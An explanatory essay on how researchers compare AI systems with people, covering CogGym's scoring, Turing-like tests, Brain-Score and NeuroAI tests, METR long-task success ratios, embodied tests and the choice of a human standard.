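Machine A ignores whether Ann could see the bag, although its score of 0.8 looks like close agreement with people. If the experimenter designed the study to test exactly that, the machine has failed it. Machine B also scores 0.8, although it hardly distinguishes the worst case from the mildest. Machine C blames Ann less for running but still scores 0.8, because squaring removes the minus sign. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that many of their experiments contain carefully designed contrasts that could show much more than a summary score does. A designer who wants to know whether a machine responds to the same details as people should report the effect of each detail separately. In this example, running adds 40 points to people's ratings and a visible bag adds 20, while for machine A the numbers are 40 and 0.

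Each option in a multiple-choice question gives one pair of numbers, the share of people who chose it and the share of the machine's ten answers that matched it. The final score is the average *R*² over all experiments.

Averages also hide how much people differ. If half the participants rate Ann's blame at 20 and half at 80, a machine that always answers 50 matches the average exactly, though nobody gave that answer. The other measure detects this difference. For ratings, it uses the earth mover's distance, which treats the two sets of answers as piles of earth and calculates how far the earth has to move, on average, to turn one pile into the other. In this example, every answer has to move 30 points on a 100-point scale, so the distance is 0.30. If half of the machine's answers were 30 and half were 70, each would have to move only 10 points, and the distance would be 0.10. For multiple-choice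 questions, CogGym uses a related measure, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

A model's repeated answers are much more alike than the answers of different people. Claude Opus showed only 10% of the human variability, Gemini 3.1 Pro 38% and GPT-5.2 72%. Wu and colleagues therefore asked the models to estimate how a group of people would answer, and compared these estimates with the real distributions. In the text experiments, Gemini's median distance from the human distributions was 0.11 for its estimates but 0.29 for its own repeated answers, no better than the 0.28 that an even spread over all possible answers gets on average. The low distances that CogGym reports show that a model can estimate how much people's answers differ, but not that its own repeated answers resemble those of a group of people.

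### How closely people agree with people

Even a perfect model of human judgment could not reach an *R*² of 1, because the human averages depend partly on chance. If a different 40 people had rated Ann's blame, the averages would have been slightly different. The noise ceiling is the best agreement any model could reach given this variation.

Experimenters can estimate it from the data they already have. They divide the participants at random into two halves, average each half's answers and correlate the two sets of averages. CogGym repeats this with 100 random divisions. The result, called split-half reliability, is too low for the whole group, because an average over half as many people contains more chance. The Spearman-Brown formula corrects for this. If *r* is the correlation between the halves, the reliability of the full group is

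*r*(full) = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

If the halves correlate at 0.80, the full group's reliability is 1.6 / 1.8 = 0.89. Another group of the same size should correlate with this one at about that level. CogGym squares the reliability, which gives 0.79 in this example, to make it comparable with the models' *R*².

The squared figure is slightly below the true noise ceiling because it is based on comparing two groups whose averages both contain chance variation, whereas a perfect model would add none. Such a model could reach an *R*² of 0.89 in the example. For CogGym's text experiments, the reference is 0.93 and the ceiling would be about 0.96, so the difference hardly matters. It matters more in small studies, where a model could exceed the human reference without anything being wrong.

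A split-half estimate can also overstate how well a new group of people would agree with the original one, since both halves took part in the same study at about the same time. Wu and colleagues repeated 15 randomly chosen experiments on their own website with 521 new participants, mainly to check that the translation had not spoiled the experiments. The new averages matched the original ones with a mean *R*² of 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is good evidence that most of the gap between the model and people is real. But 0.84 is well below the split-half references, and in three of the 15 experiments Gemini matched the original participants better than the new participants did.

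### Where the models differ from people

| *R*² with people's average answers | Text | Images | Video |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| Best model, all experiments | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Best model, experiments with enough individual data | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.23 |
| Human reference | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.92 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best score everywhere except the 0.60, which is Grok 4.3's. The models are far from both random and the human reference. Wu and colleagues could estimate the human reference only where they had enough individual answers, so the third row is the fairer comparison.

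Gemini averaged 0.43 on all 85 video experiments but 0.23 on the 62 with enough individual data, and the two scores are hard to reconcile. If both averages cover the full sets, the other 23 experiments must average 0.97, which is higher than the human reference. Video is clearly the weakest format on either score, but the 0.43 may be too high. The video scores also come mainly from Google's and Alibaba's models, with none for Claude or GPT.

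Among models with downloadable weights, larger ones match people better. Newer models do not consistently match people better than older ones of the same size, and scores have risen much more slowly than on tests of mathematics and programming. Wu and colleagues suggest that developers can train models on millions of mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check, but cannot do the same with questions about blame. Training on psychological data does not necessarily improve the match. Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on people's answers in experiments, scored 0.42 on text, while the ordinary chat version of Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.48.

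Gemini resembles people least in physical reasoning, with an average of 0.33 for images and 0.24 for video. In one experiment, participants saw an object under a cloth and chose which of two uncovered objects it was. The object was a bicycle, and 97% of the 29 people recognized it. Gemini and GPT-5.2 chose a table every time, and Claude Opus did so nine times out of ten, because the cloth had a flat top and seemed to have four legs. People consider how cloth hangs over things, while the models apparently matched the outline. The team picked this example for its extreme disagreement, but it fits the poor results of earlier models on IntPhys 2.

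Scores also vary greatly within a topic, and even between experiments from the same paper. Claude and Gemini tend to do badly on the same experiments, so switching to another company's model would probably not solve the problem.

The distance from the human reference is easy to misread, because the reference describes agreement between groups. A single person agrees with a group much less well. Suppose that 30 people answered every question and that their averages have a reliability of 0.96. Running the general form of the Spearman-Brown formula backwards gives the reliability of one person's answers:

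0.96 / (30 − 29 × 0.96) = 0.44

One person's *R*² with the average of 30 others would then be about 0.43. The number of participants is invented but typical of such studies. On this estimate, the best model, with an *R*² of 0.59 on text, is closer to the average than a typical person is. A machine can therefore score well below the noise ceiling without being further from the average than an individual person is. It can also be close to the average without resembling any individual, since real people have consistent quirks that an average lacks.

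### Different or better

A machine may also differ from people because it reasons better than they do. In one CogGym experiment, a hidden program produced the numbers 15, 39 and 35, and participants judged whether it was likely to produce 41. Only 2 of 11 people said yes. The models always said yes because all four numbers are odd, which is no worse an answer than people's. People seem to have weighed the odd-number rule against others, such as "numbers in the teens and thirties".

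Wu and colleagues argue that superior reasoning does not explain the low scores. In the 11 experiments for which the original papers report human accuracy, people averaged 79% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 73%, a difference that is not statistically significant. Gemini also resembled people more in the experiments where it was more accurate relative to them (correlation 0.72). If being more accurate made the model less human-like, this correlation should have been negative.

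Eleven experiments are only 4% of the total, and the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from 0.19 to 0.93. A positive correlation is also partly unavoidable, because where most people are right, a machine has to be right to agree with them. The evidence still makes it unlikely that Gemini was far better than people at these 11 tasks, but we can infer little from it about the other 247 or about the stronger models that have come out since.

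The team replies that most of those 247 have no right answer, so a machine could not do better than people on them. This is convincing for questions about blame, but less so where some answers are more reasonable than others, as with the numbers, or where the participants overlooked something.

A model might also match people's answers because it has memorized the published papers that the experiments come from. Gemini could name the source of 29 of 175 experiments from the materials alone, but how well it remembered a title was not significantly related to how closely it matched people's answers.

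CogGym also leaves out behavior that develops over time, because its format does not yet support repeated economic games, conversations between several participants, or tasks in which each decision affects the next question. A player who meets the same partner for ten rounds can learn whether to trust him, and can forgive him once and then stop forgiving, while a single round shows only her first guess. The analysis also excludes response times, which often help psychologists distinguish a quick impression from careful reasoning.

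### Asking judges who gave the answer

An examiner can show people an answer and ask whether a human gave it, as in Turing's imitation game, instead of calculating a correlation. *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026) reports 72,191 such tests. The team collected answers from 636 people and 37 AI systems in six tasks. Then 1,916 human judges looked at one answer at a time and decided whether it came from a person or a machine. Half of the answers came from people and half from machines.

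*Can Machines Imitate Humans?*, the study's 2025 preprint, defines "imitation detectability" as the average of the judges' accuracy on human answers and their accuracy on machine answers. It is 1 if judges always identify the source correctly and 0.5 if they do no better than guessing.

| Task | Human answers judged human | Machine answers judged machine | Detectability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing a caption for an image | 67% | 46% | 0.57 |
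| Giving a word association | 58% | 47% | 0.53 |
| Holding a conversation | 66% | 47% | 0.57 |
| Naming the main color of an image | 55% | 61% | 0.58 |
| Naming three objects in an image | 53% | 63% | 0.58 |
| Moving the eyes over an image | 63% | 50% | 0.57 |

The judges did only slightly better than guessing, even though the systems were old and some were very simple. They called the speakers human 67% of the time when the chatbot Blenderbot talked to a copy of itself, compared with 64% when two people talked to each other.

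When judges rarely detect the machines, the machines may be good imitators or the judges may be bad at spotting them. As a check, Zhang and colleagues laid identical eye movements over different images, and judges were right about these only half the time. The judges evidently did not know what human eye movements look like, so their failure to spot the machines in this task is weak evidence that the machines resemble people.

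Simple computer programs found differences that people missed. After training on labeled examples, one program correctly identified 72% of the human captions and 83% of the machine captions without seeing the images. In the object task, another identified 90% of the human answers and 72% of the machine answers. The programs were trained on far more examples than the judges saw, and people did better at captions when both had the same small number. Still, the programs' success shows that the machines' answers differed systematically from people's.

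Judges also do much better when they can ask questions. In a live version, they questioned a person and GPT-3.5 together and identified both correctly every time. GPT-3.5's replies sometimes stated that it was an AI. When the team used Llama 3 without its safeguards, the judges made mistakes, but fewer in longer conversations.

Another recent study shows how much a model's instructions affect whether people take it for a human. Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, reports that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time when it had instructions to play a particular character. The figure was 36% without them, according to UC San Diego's *AI can seem more human than real humans*. The model was equally intelligent both times, so the 37-point difference measures the effect of the instructions.

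### Whether likeness belongs in a test of intelligence

A machine's skill at a task is partly independent of how well it passes for human. Zhang and colleagues found that one captioning program, GIT, scored higher than another, BLIP, on a standard measure of quality, but that BLIP was better at passing for human.

The philosopher Ned Block raised a more basic objection in 1981. A machine with an enormous table of stored replies could give the same answers as a person without thinking. No real system works like this, but the example shows that matching answers do not prove that the processes behind them are the same. Ying and colleagues make this point using the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels of description: the problem a system solves, the procedure it uses, and the physical parts that carry out the procedure. Experiments like CogGym's mostly concern the first level. Brain recordings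 and controlled changes to the task can provide some evidence about the procedure.

According to Wu and colleagues, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, a 2024 paper by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, argues that fully replicating human behavior with an AI model is inherently intractable. This means that the computation needed grows so fast with the size of the problem that no realistic machine could solve it in general. CogGym could not refute this, because a model might reach the noise ceiling on all 258 experiments and still behave differently from people in untested situations. But the argument sets no limit on how high a model can score on a particular set of experiments, and it leaves open whether a machine could do as well as people by behaving differently.

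A *Science* article from August 2026 argues for moving away from human comparisons of this kind altogether. The article objects to judging AI by whether it can imitate, match or replace a human, according to CHIA's *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), a summary by a University of Cambridge research center. Ying and colleagues defend human-likeness for narrower purposes, because people can work more easily with a machine whose behavior they can predict, and researchers can use a human-like model to simulate study participants. They exclude tasks such as proving theorems, where copying human mistakes would make the machine worse.

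A test of human-level intelligence should therefore score a machine's correct answers separately from how closely its pattern of answers matches people's. The second score helps an examiner judge how safely findings about people apply to the machine.

Matching people's answers does measure an ability when the task is to predict those answers. People constantly have to predict how others will react, for example whether a joke will offend or whether customers will find a price unfair, and these predictions can be checked against what the others actually say. An examiner could describe the broken vase to people and machines, ask both to predict how a group will divide the blame, and score both against the group's real answers. This test would belong under what Burnell and colleagues call social cognition. CogGym already collects such predictions from models, and the best models are off by an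 average of 0.10 in the text experiments. It does not collect the same predictions from individual people, so it is unclear whether 0.10 is better or worse than human level.

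## What neuroscience can add

Psychologists infer mental abilities from what people say and do. Neuroscientists can also study the brain, and they sometimes find that what looks like one ability is really two. Test designers can use such findings to decide which abilities to test separately. Some neuroscientists would go further and require a machine to resemble the brain internally, or to control a body as skillfully as an animal does.

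### Abilities that brain injuries separate

In 1953 a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing parts of both temporal lobes, including much of the hippocampus. Afterwards Molaison could still hold a conversation, recall his childhood and repeat a string of digits, but he could not form lasting memories of new events and soon forgot people he had just met. So using old memories and forming new ones must depend on partly different areas of the brain. Molaison could also still learn some skills. When the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star that he could see only in a mirror, he improved over several days, although he never remembered having done it before.

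A single patient's results could also mean that forming lasting memories is harder than repeating digits, and that any serious injury affects the harder task first. Neuropsychologists rule this out by finding a patient with the opposite problem, and they call the pair of cases a double dissociation. Around 1970, Elizabeth Warrington and Tim Shallice described a man who could reliably repeat only one or two digits but learned lists of words normally.

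Brain imaging provides weaker evidence of the same kind. Scanners that track blood flow show that the areas most active when people read sentences hardly respond when they do arithmetic. Researchers can learn from such scans which areas take part in a task, but not whether a person could do the task without those areas. Imaging can also link abilities that seem unrelated. Remembering a past birthday and imagining a future one activate many of the same areas, and many patients with damage like Molaison's have trouble imagining new scenes.

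A language model that knows Roman history but retains nothing from yesterday's conversation resembles Molaison in this one respect. A history exam would not reveal the problem in either. Intelligence tests can also miss the effects of damage to the frontal lobes. In 1963 Milner reported on patients who sorted cards by color, shape or number and had to work out the rule from being told "right" or "wrong". When she changed the rule without warning, patients who had lost part of a frontal lobe often kept following the old one, though their IQ scores had hardly changed. Claude Haiku did something similar in the farm game, when it recognized its mistake but kept building. The cause may be quite different in a model, but the patients' results show why a designer should test the ability to change strategy separately from reasoning.

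### Functions that developers rarely test

*Cognitive Dark Matter* (Mineault, Griffiths and Escola, 2026) applies this kind of thinking to the benchmarks AI companies use. Mineault and colleagues define cognitive dark matter as brain functions that shape behavior but are hard to infer from behavior alone. An online essay, for example, contains its author's conclusions but seldom the moment she noticed her first idea was wrong. Models learn mostly from such finished products, so the researchers expect models to be weak at the processes that produced them. They believe this explains AI's jagged profile, with very high scores on some abilities and very low scores on others.

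They sort brain functions into three tiers, which they adapted from a 2025 review of AI agents.

| Tier | State of AI | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | High ability, sometimes superhuman | Understanding language, recognizing faces, visual perception |
| 2 | Partial progress | Planning, logical reasoning, working memory, attention |
| 3 | Rarely explored | Cognitive flexibility, suppressing a response, theory of mind, self-reflection, lifelong learning, emotional intelligence |

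Mineault and colleagues then collected the 37 benchmarks that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI reported when they launched Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 in late 2025. They classified each benchmark by the highest tier it tests, which was the second tier for nearly all. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires flexibility, and τ²-bench, which requires a model to cooperate with customers who need technical support.

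A language model, GPT-5.2, did the sorting. The researchers ran it 50 times to see whether its labels were stable, but it could make the same mistake every time, and only a comparison with human experts would show whether the labels are right. The result also follows partly from how the categories are defined. If the third tier consists of functions that AI researchers have rarely explored, we should expect few benchmarks to test them. It is more informative that three leading companies were still neglecting these functions at the end of 2025. Researchers elsewhere have made many tests of theory of mind, but companies have less reason to improve a score they do not publish.

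The paper singles out six functions: metacognition, flexibility, lifelong learning, emotional intelligence, common sense about the physical and social world, and abductive reasoning. Abductive reasoning means proposing a new explanation for an observation, as a scientist does when she suggests a new cause for a disease. It does not appear by name in any of the tiers, so the sorting provides no direct evidence that companies neglect it. Lifelong learning does appear in the tiers. A teenager can learn to drive in about a dozen hours and still drive years later, whereas developers usually have to retrain a model for it to learn anything new permanently.

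To illustrate the first two functions, the team asked three models, ten times each, to write a web page for practicing chess endgames, with three positions in which White can checkmate in one move. The models wrote hundreds of lines of working code for the board, but often used impossible positions, such as one with White to move while Black was already in check. Some of the programs had loaded a chess library that could have checked the positions. The team repeatedly pointed out the errors to Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, but it kept inventing positions instead of using the library. A person who was bad at inventing positions would probably have noticed and changed her method.

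Such examples go out of date quickly, as Mineault and colleagues acknowledge. They also cite ARC-AGI's puzzles as evidence that models struggle with unfamiliar rules, but GPT-6.2 now solves over 95% of ARC-AGI-2. Their list is more useful as a guide to what to test than as a description of current models.

Their main aim is to collect new training data. They examined 21 large sets of human brain recordings and found that most concerned vision and language, which models already handle well. They propose recording people's brain activity, eye movements and spoken thoughts during tasks that require the neglected functions, starting with about 500 hours, and training models on the results. This could conflict with testing, because a game stops being a good test of flexibility once developers train models on recordings of people playing it, and examiners will then need another game.

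### Recovering from mistakes in long tasks

Mineault and colleagues also look for signs of the missing functions in how models perform on long tasks. Their data come from the research organization METR, which gives AI agents software tasks and estimates how long each one takes a skilled person. A model's *t*50 is the task length, measured in human working time, at which it succeeds on 50% of attempts, and its *t*80 is the length at which it succeeds on 80%. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reports that *t*80 is four to six times shorter than *t*50.

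Suppose an agent runs the same risk of a fatal mistake in every minute of a task. If it succeeds at 80% of 20-minute tasks, it will succeed at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 51% of 60-minute tasks, so *t*80 is about a third of *t*50. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) derived the exact ratio, ln 0.8 / ln 0.5 = 0.32, and showed that this simple model fitted METR's early data reasonably well.

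According to Mineault and colleagues, the ratio has been about 0.2 for leading models since GPT-4, and it is 0.04 for people. To see what this means, imagine three agents that all have a *t*50 of 100 minutes. If the ratio is *r*, an agent's success rate on tasks of length *t* is

*S*(*t*) = 0.5^((*t*/*t*50)^*k*), where *k* = ln 0.32 / ln *r*

When *k* is 1, the risk per minute is constant. When *k* is below 1, the risk seems to fall as the task goes on.

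| Ratio | *k* | Success on 10-minute tasks | Length at which success is 80% | Success on 1,000-minute tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1 | 93% | 32 minutes | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 0.7 | 87% | 20 minutes | 3% |
| 0.04 | 0.35 | 73% | 4 minutes | 21% |

The third agent does far better on the longest tasks. Mineault and colleagues suggest that people do this by monitoring their own work and recovering from errors, and that models have only partly learned to do the same. Between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Mythos, *t*50 rose from 4 minutes to 16 hours, a factor of 240, while the ratio stayed about the same. If so, newer models make fewer mistakes but are not relatively better at recovering from them.

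A low ratio is not simply an advantage, though, since the third agent fails at more than a quarter of the 10-minute tasks. Ord makes the same point in his February 2026 essay *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, where he gives up the idea of a constant risk. He relies on a reanalysis by Hamilton (2026), who estimated *k* at about 0.37 for people and between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models. Hamilton stresses that the data are limited and that METR's differently shaped curve fits them about equally well.

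The human figure is particularly uncertain. Mineault and colleagues calculated it from two points on METR's curve, 50% success at about 90 minutes and 20% at 16 hours. The ratio of 0.04 implies that people fail at one in five tasks of less than four minutes, which nobody measured for this calculation. The curve also combines people of different ability, which Ord warns could produce a low ratio by itself. If half the testers have a *t*50 of one hour, the other half have a *t*50 of eight hours, and everyone's risk of failure stays constant during a task, the whole group has a *t*50 of about 2.4 hours. A single person with that *t*50 and a constant risk would succeed at 1% of 16-hour tasks, but the group succeeds at 12.5% because the abler half still succeeds at a quarter of them.

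Mixing easy and hard tasks has the same effect on a model's curve. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that when a curve of METR's type has a ratio below 0.25, the risk within each task could be falling, constant or rising. Repeated attempts at the same tasks are more informative, and in METR's data they gave no evidence of a falling risk. For several leading models, the risk appeared to rise. But this conclusion assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as the same steps in a short one, and the assumption failed in Zhao's experiments with two open models. Among runs of one of them, Qwen3-8B, that had gone well through step 18, 1.8% failed in steps 19 to 24 when the task ended at step 24, compared with 13.4% when it continued to step 48.

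The ratios of 0.2 and 0.04 are therefore poor evidence about metacognition. METR's tasks are also becoming too easy for the best models, and METR (2026) warned in March that its results increasingly depend on choices in the analysis. An examiner could test recovery from errors directly by planting an error, such as a wrong figure in a spreadsheet, halfway through a task and recording how often people and models notice and correct it.

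### Predicting brain activity from a network

A machine might also be compared with people by its internal activity. The best-known method is Brain-Score, which Schrimpf, Kubilius and colleagues (2018), in *Brain-Score*, introduced to find out which artificial networks for recognizing objects are most like the brain. An artificial network consists of layers of simple units, and each image produces a pattern of activity in each layer. *Brain-Like Object Recognition with High-Performing Shallow Recurrent ANNs* (2019) describes the recordings. The comparison with the brain works as follows:

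1. Experimenters show monkeys 2,560 images of objects on unrelated backgrounds, for a tenth of a second each. They record the responses at 88 sites in area V4 and 168 in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), a later stage of visual processing that is important for recognizing objects.
2. They give the network the same images and record the activity of its units.
3. Using some of the images, they find weights that turn the units' activity into a prediction of each site's response.
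4. They predict the responses to the remaining images and correlate the predictions with the recordings, allowing for the noise ceiling.
5. They repeat this for each layer and report the one that predicts best.

Suppose a layer has only two units. Three images produce activities of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and a site in the monkey's brain fires 30, 10 and 40 times per second in response. Weights of 30 and 10 fit these responses exactly. If a fourth image produces activities of (0.5, 1), the predicted rate is 30 × 0.5 + 10 × 1 = 25 times per second. A real layer has thousands of units, so experimenters first compress them. *Joint rotational invariance and adversarial training of a dual-stream Transformer* (2022) describes a version that uses 25 combinations of units.

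The overall Brain-Score also includes behavior, measured by whether a network succeeds and fails on the same images as people. The platform has since expanded to dozens of datasets and now covers the human language system, according to MIT Quest, a research group that helps develop it.

A high score may come partly from fitting the mapping's weights to the brain data, and not only from the network's similarity to the brain. *Scaling brain models* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) studied more than 600 models and treated this fitted mapping as one of three resources that can be scaled up, along with the network's original training and further training on brain data. Scaling up the mapping makes sense when the goal is to predict brain activity as well as possible, but an examiner who wants to compare networks should use the same mapping for all of them and keep it as simple as possible.

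Very different networks also get nearly the same score. In *System identification of neural systems* (2023), the scores of markedly different designs had a standard deviation of only about 0.02 in V4 and IT. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (2026) found many distinct models equivalent by this measure and proposes a stricter measure. Activity in V4 resembles activity in some brain areas more than in others, so a model of V4 should show the same pattern of resemblances. A network that matches V4 well but resembles IT too much or too little would fail.

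A network can apparently become better at a human task while becoming less human-like, so a Brain-Score cannot replace a test of ability. *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models* (2023) compared 135 networks and found that those with higher accuracy on ImageNet, a standard test of recognizing objects in photographs, predicted IT activity less well. Training networks to represent objects more as people do partly solved the problem.

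### Comparing the machine with a second brain

A network's score for predicting brain activity means little unless we know how well another real brain would score. If one monkey's brain activity predicts another's with a score of 0.70, a network that scores 0.65 is almost as good a match as another monkey. *Brain-Model Evaluations Need the NeuroAI Turing Test* (Feather, Khosla and colleagues, 2025) proposes that a complete model of the brain should have to match both behavior and internal activity as closely as one individual matches another.

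To compare internal activity, the researchers choose a distance measure and calculate it between every pair of animals or people, then between the model and each individual. They compare the two sets of distances with a statistical test. The model passes if the test finds no significant difference and the model's distances are not systematically larger.

This rule is easier to pass with less data. With three monkeys and a measure that is the same in both directions, there are three distances between monkeys and three between the model and a monkey. Even if all three of the model's distances are larger, a rank-sum test, which compares only the order of the values, gives a two-sided *p* of 2/20 = 0.10. The difference can therefore never be significant at the usual 5% level, however unlike a brain the model is. The second condition could exclude such a model only if the researchers have decided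 how much larger its distances may be. A better rule would require evidence that the difference is below a limit fixed in advance.

Feather and colleagues reviewed earlier results by this standard. In some visual areas of monkey and mouse brains, models matched an animal's brain about 90% as well as another animal's brain did. Models also came close to the standard in a part of the rodent brain involved in navigation. They fell far short in a frontal area of the monkey brain during a task that required predicting motion, and models of human hearing and language had not reached the standard either. Feather and colleagues conclude that the classic vision benchmarks are nearly saturated and that researchers need harder ones. They also note that a model may match individual brains better than other brains do because it resembles an average brain, much as a model can be closer to people's average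 answers than a typical person is.

The full test would be a poor way to decide whether an AI system is human-level. A system that multiplies eight-digit numbers instantly would fail, like the machine in Turing's game, because it calculates too well to behave like a person. An independent laboratory also could not compare GPT-6.2 Astra with a brain, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give outside examiners access to the internal activity of their leading models.

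### Whether the mechanism should count

David Marr's three levels of description make the question easier to state. For a machine that multiplies, the computational level is the problem of finding the product of two numbers. The algorithmic level is the procedure, such as long multiplication or looking up the answer in a table, and the implementation level is the machine's transistors. Turing's test concerns only the computational level, and Feather and colleagues want to add the algorithmic level.

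Burnell and colleagues at DeepMind leave mechanism out of their taxonomy and consider only what a system can accomplish, and there is a good case for this. Someone who needs correct invoices has no reason to care whether the software multiplies the way people do. Nobody knows which features of the brain are necessary for intelligence and which are accidents of evolution, so a capable machine might fail a test of resemblance to the brain because of an irrelevant difference. Resemblance and skill can also change in opposite directions, as the 135 vision networks show.

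Knowing how a machine works can help us predict what it will do in new situations. Suppose one machine uses long multiplication and another has a table of all products up to 99 × 99. Both get every two-digit problem right, but only the first can multiply 100 by 101. We could predict this from their procedures, but not from their scores. Mineault and colleagues argue that people misjudge AI for a similar reason. If an AI can program a chessboard, we expect it to check that the positions on the board are legal, because we assume its skill comes from a mind like ours. They also cite studies in which training vision networks on brain recordings made them harder to fool with deliberately altered images, which suggests that some brain-like features help in unfamiliar situations.

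The multiplication example gives a reason to learn a machine's procedure, but it does not show that the procedure has to be brain-like. A chip that does long multiplication is predictable, even though no brain works that way. The examiner could also have discovered the table without opening the machine, by asking one three-digit question. New, well-controlled tasks can often replace an inspection of a machine's internals.

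Inspecting a machine's internal workings is most valuable when the situations that would best test it are too rare, slow or dangerous to try out. An examiner can't have a machine run a company for ten years to see whether it does it well, but might find out by inspection whether it keeps track of its commitments or reconstructs them from whatever text is in front of it. For a claim of human-level intelligence, performance should determine the score, and evidence about the mechanism should affect how far we trust that score beyond the tested tasks.

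### Tests that require a body

The tests described so far leave out most of what brains evolved to do. In *Catalyzing Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence through NeuroAI*, Zador, Escola and colleagues (2022) point out that AI could beat anyone at chess, but nobody had built an effective system that could walk to a shelf, take down the chess set and put out the pieces. They propose an embodied Turing test, in which an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, passes if its behavior is indistinguishable from the living animal's. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel might have to jump from tree to tree.

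Zador and colleagues argue that evolution has refined animals' perception and movement for more than 500 million years, while abstract thought may be less than 100,000 years old and depends on these older abilities. If so, most of the work of building general AI is matching animals, and the step from there to human intelligence is comparatively small. They suggest starting with artificial worms and flies and continuing through fish and rodents to primates. Neuroscientists already have detailed recordings of how the real animals move and behave, which can serve as the standard for judging the artificial ones. Zador and colleagues also want the artificial animals to cope with unexpected changes, as real animals do.

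In 2022 no system was close to passing the embodied test. Two years later, Diego Aldarondo, Bence Ölveczky and colleagues published a simulated rat in *Nature*. A network controlled its realistic body and learned to imitate the recorded movements of real rats. The network's activity predicted activity in the motor areas of the rats' brains better than measurements of the rats' own movements did. This is an advance in simulating movement, and it connects the embodied test to comparisons with brains. But the simulated rat copied movements it was given, and did not have to find food, avoid a cat or decide what to do next.

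AI has developed in a different order from the one Zador and colleagues recommended. GPT-6 Astra can work out unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, but nobody has built an artificial beaver that behaves convincingly like a real one. This is evidence that a machine can reason well without first mastering an animal's skills. Those skills may still be hard to develop, and a system without them could not do most manual jobs.

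*The Tong Test* (Peng, Han and colleagues, 2024) proposes testing physical and social skills together in a virtual world. "Tong" means "general" in Chinese. Each task would be a change from one kind of situation to another, such as from an empty cup to a full one. The software could generate an unlimited number of tasks by varying the rooms, objects and people. It would grade five abilities (vision, language, reasoning, movement and learning) and the machine's values, each on five levels, and report the six results separately.

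The most original part of Peng and colleagues' test is that the machine sometimes gets no instructions. It might enter a room where a cup stands at the edge of a table, or where a baby is crying on the floor. They want to see whether it does something useful without being asked, which they take as a sign of its values. Burnell and colleagues deliberately exclude such tendencies from their list of abilities.

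If the machine leaves the cup where it is, the examiner cannot tell whether it failed to see the danger, could not grasp the cup or did not care. To help distinguish these, the examiner could ask the machine whether anything in the room is likely to break and, in another room, ask it to move a cup away from the edge. A machine that succeeds at both but never acts unprompted has the necessary perception and skill, so it lacks initiative or concern for the cup. The examiner should also test people in the same rooms, since some of them would leave the cup alone too.

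Peng and colleagues describe their platform in detail but report no scores for any AI system. An unlimited supply of tasks does not guarantee variety, because a program can generate a million kitchens that all pose the same problem. Their plan to supply any missing ability from a built-in library would let a language model without vision take part, but some of its results would reflect the library's abilities instead of its own. The report on each machine would have to state which abilities the library supplied.

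Whether a test of human-level intelligence should measure physical skill depends on the claim being tested. A paralyzed person who cannot lift a cup may still understand how to make coffee. If the claim is about thinking, a machine's clumsy hand likewise should not lower its score, and the examiner can let it direct someone else's hands. If the claim is that a machine can do most human jobs, physical skill matters as much as planning, and the examiner should test both.

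## Setting the human standard

The meaning of "human-level" depends on which humans took the test and how they took it. Suppose a machine scores 30 out of 40 on a test of reasoning, and examiners have given the same test to three groups of people. They can compare the machine with each group by subtracting the group's mean score from 30 and dividing the result by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely its scores are spread. If the group's scores follow a bell curve, the examiners can convert this number to a percentile, the percentage of the group that the machine outscores.

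| Group | Mean | Standard deviation | Calculation | Machine's percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General sample of adults | 25 | 5 | (30 − 25) / 5 = 1.00 | 84th |
| University graduates | 29 | 4 | (30 − 29) / 4 = 0.25 | 60th |
| Experts | 35 | 3 | (30 − 35) / 3 = −1.67 | 5th |

A machine could outscore five in six adults but score lower than 19 in 20 experts, so a company and a critic could truthfully describe its performance in very different ways.

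In spring 2026, a forecasting program got a similarly mixed result in the Metaculus Cup, a contest in predicting real events. The program ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from 2025. According to *AI forecasting in 2026*, it ranked 33rd among 1,130 people, in the top 3%. But only 54 of them had made predictions on more than three quarters of the questions, and everyone who beat the program was in that group. Among those 54 it also ranked 33rd, which is below the middle.

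### Which humans

The median adult is a suitable standard for a claim that a machine thinks as well as an ordinary person. This standard is low for professional skills such as reading X-rays, which the median adult lacks, but high for following a story or recognizing a face. Few people would match the median on everything. For example, if scores on ten abilities all correlate with each other at 0.5, only one person in 11 is above the median on all ten.

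Hendrycks and colleagues chose a well-educated adult as the human standard. This raises the standard for mathematics and general knowledge but barely changes it for hearing or reaction time. "Well-educated" could mean a high-school diploma or a doctorate, so an examiner has to define it. In the example above, replacing the general sample with graduates lowers the machine's rank by 24 percentile points.

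Experts are the natural standard for the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, because the people who do economically valuable work have usually trained for it. A machine would have to match accountants at accounting and nurses at nursing, which no single person can do. However, the standard makes no sense for some basic abilities, such as remembering a conversation from earlier in the day, because nobody does them as a profession.

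To show that machines have surpassed every human, examiners would need to compare them with the best person alive, but they can only test the people they recruit. In the general sample above, the best of 10 people would score about 33 on average, and the best of 100 about 37 or 38. A machine that scores 35 would probably beat the best person in a study of 10 and lose to the best in a study of 100. Burnell and colleagues mention the highest score in the sample as a possible standard but note that its uncertainty is hard to quantify.

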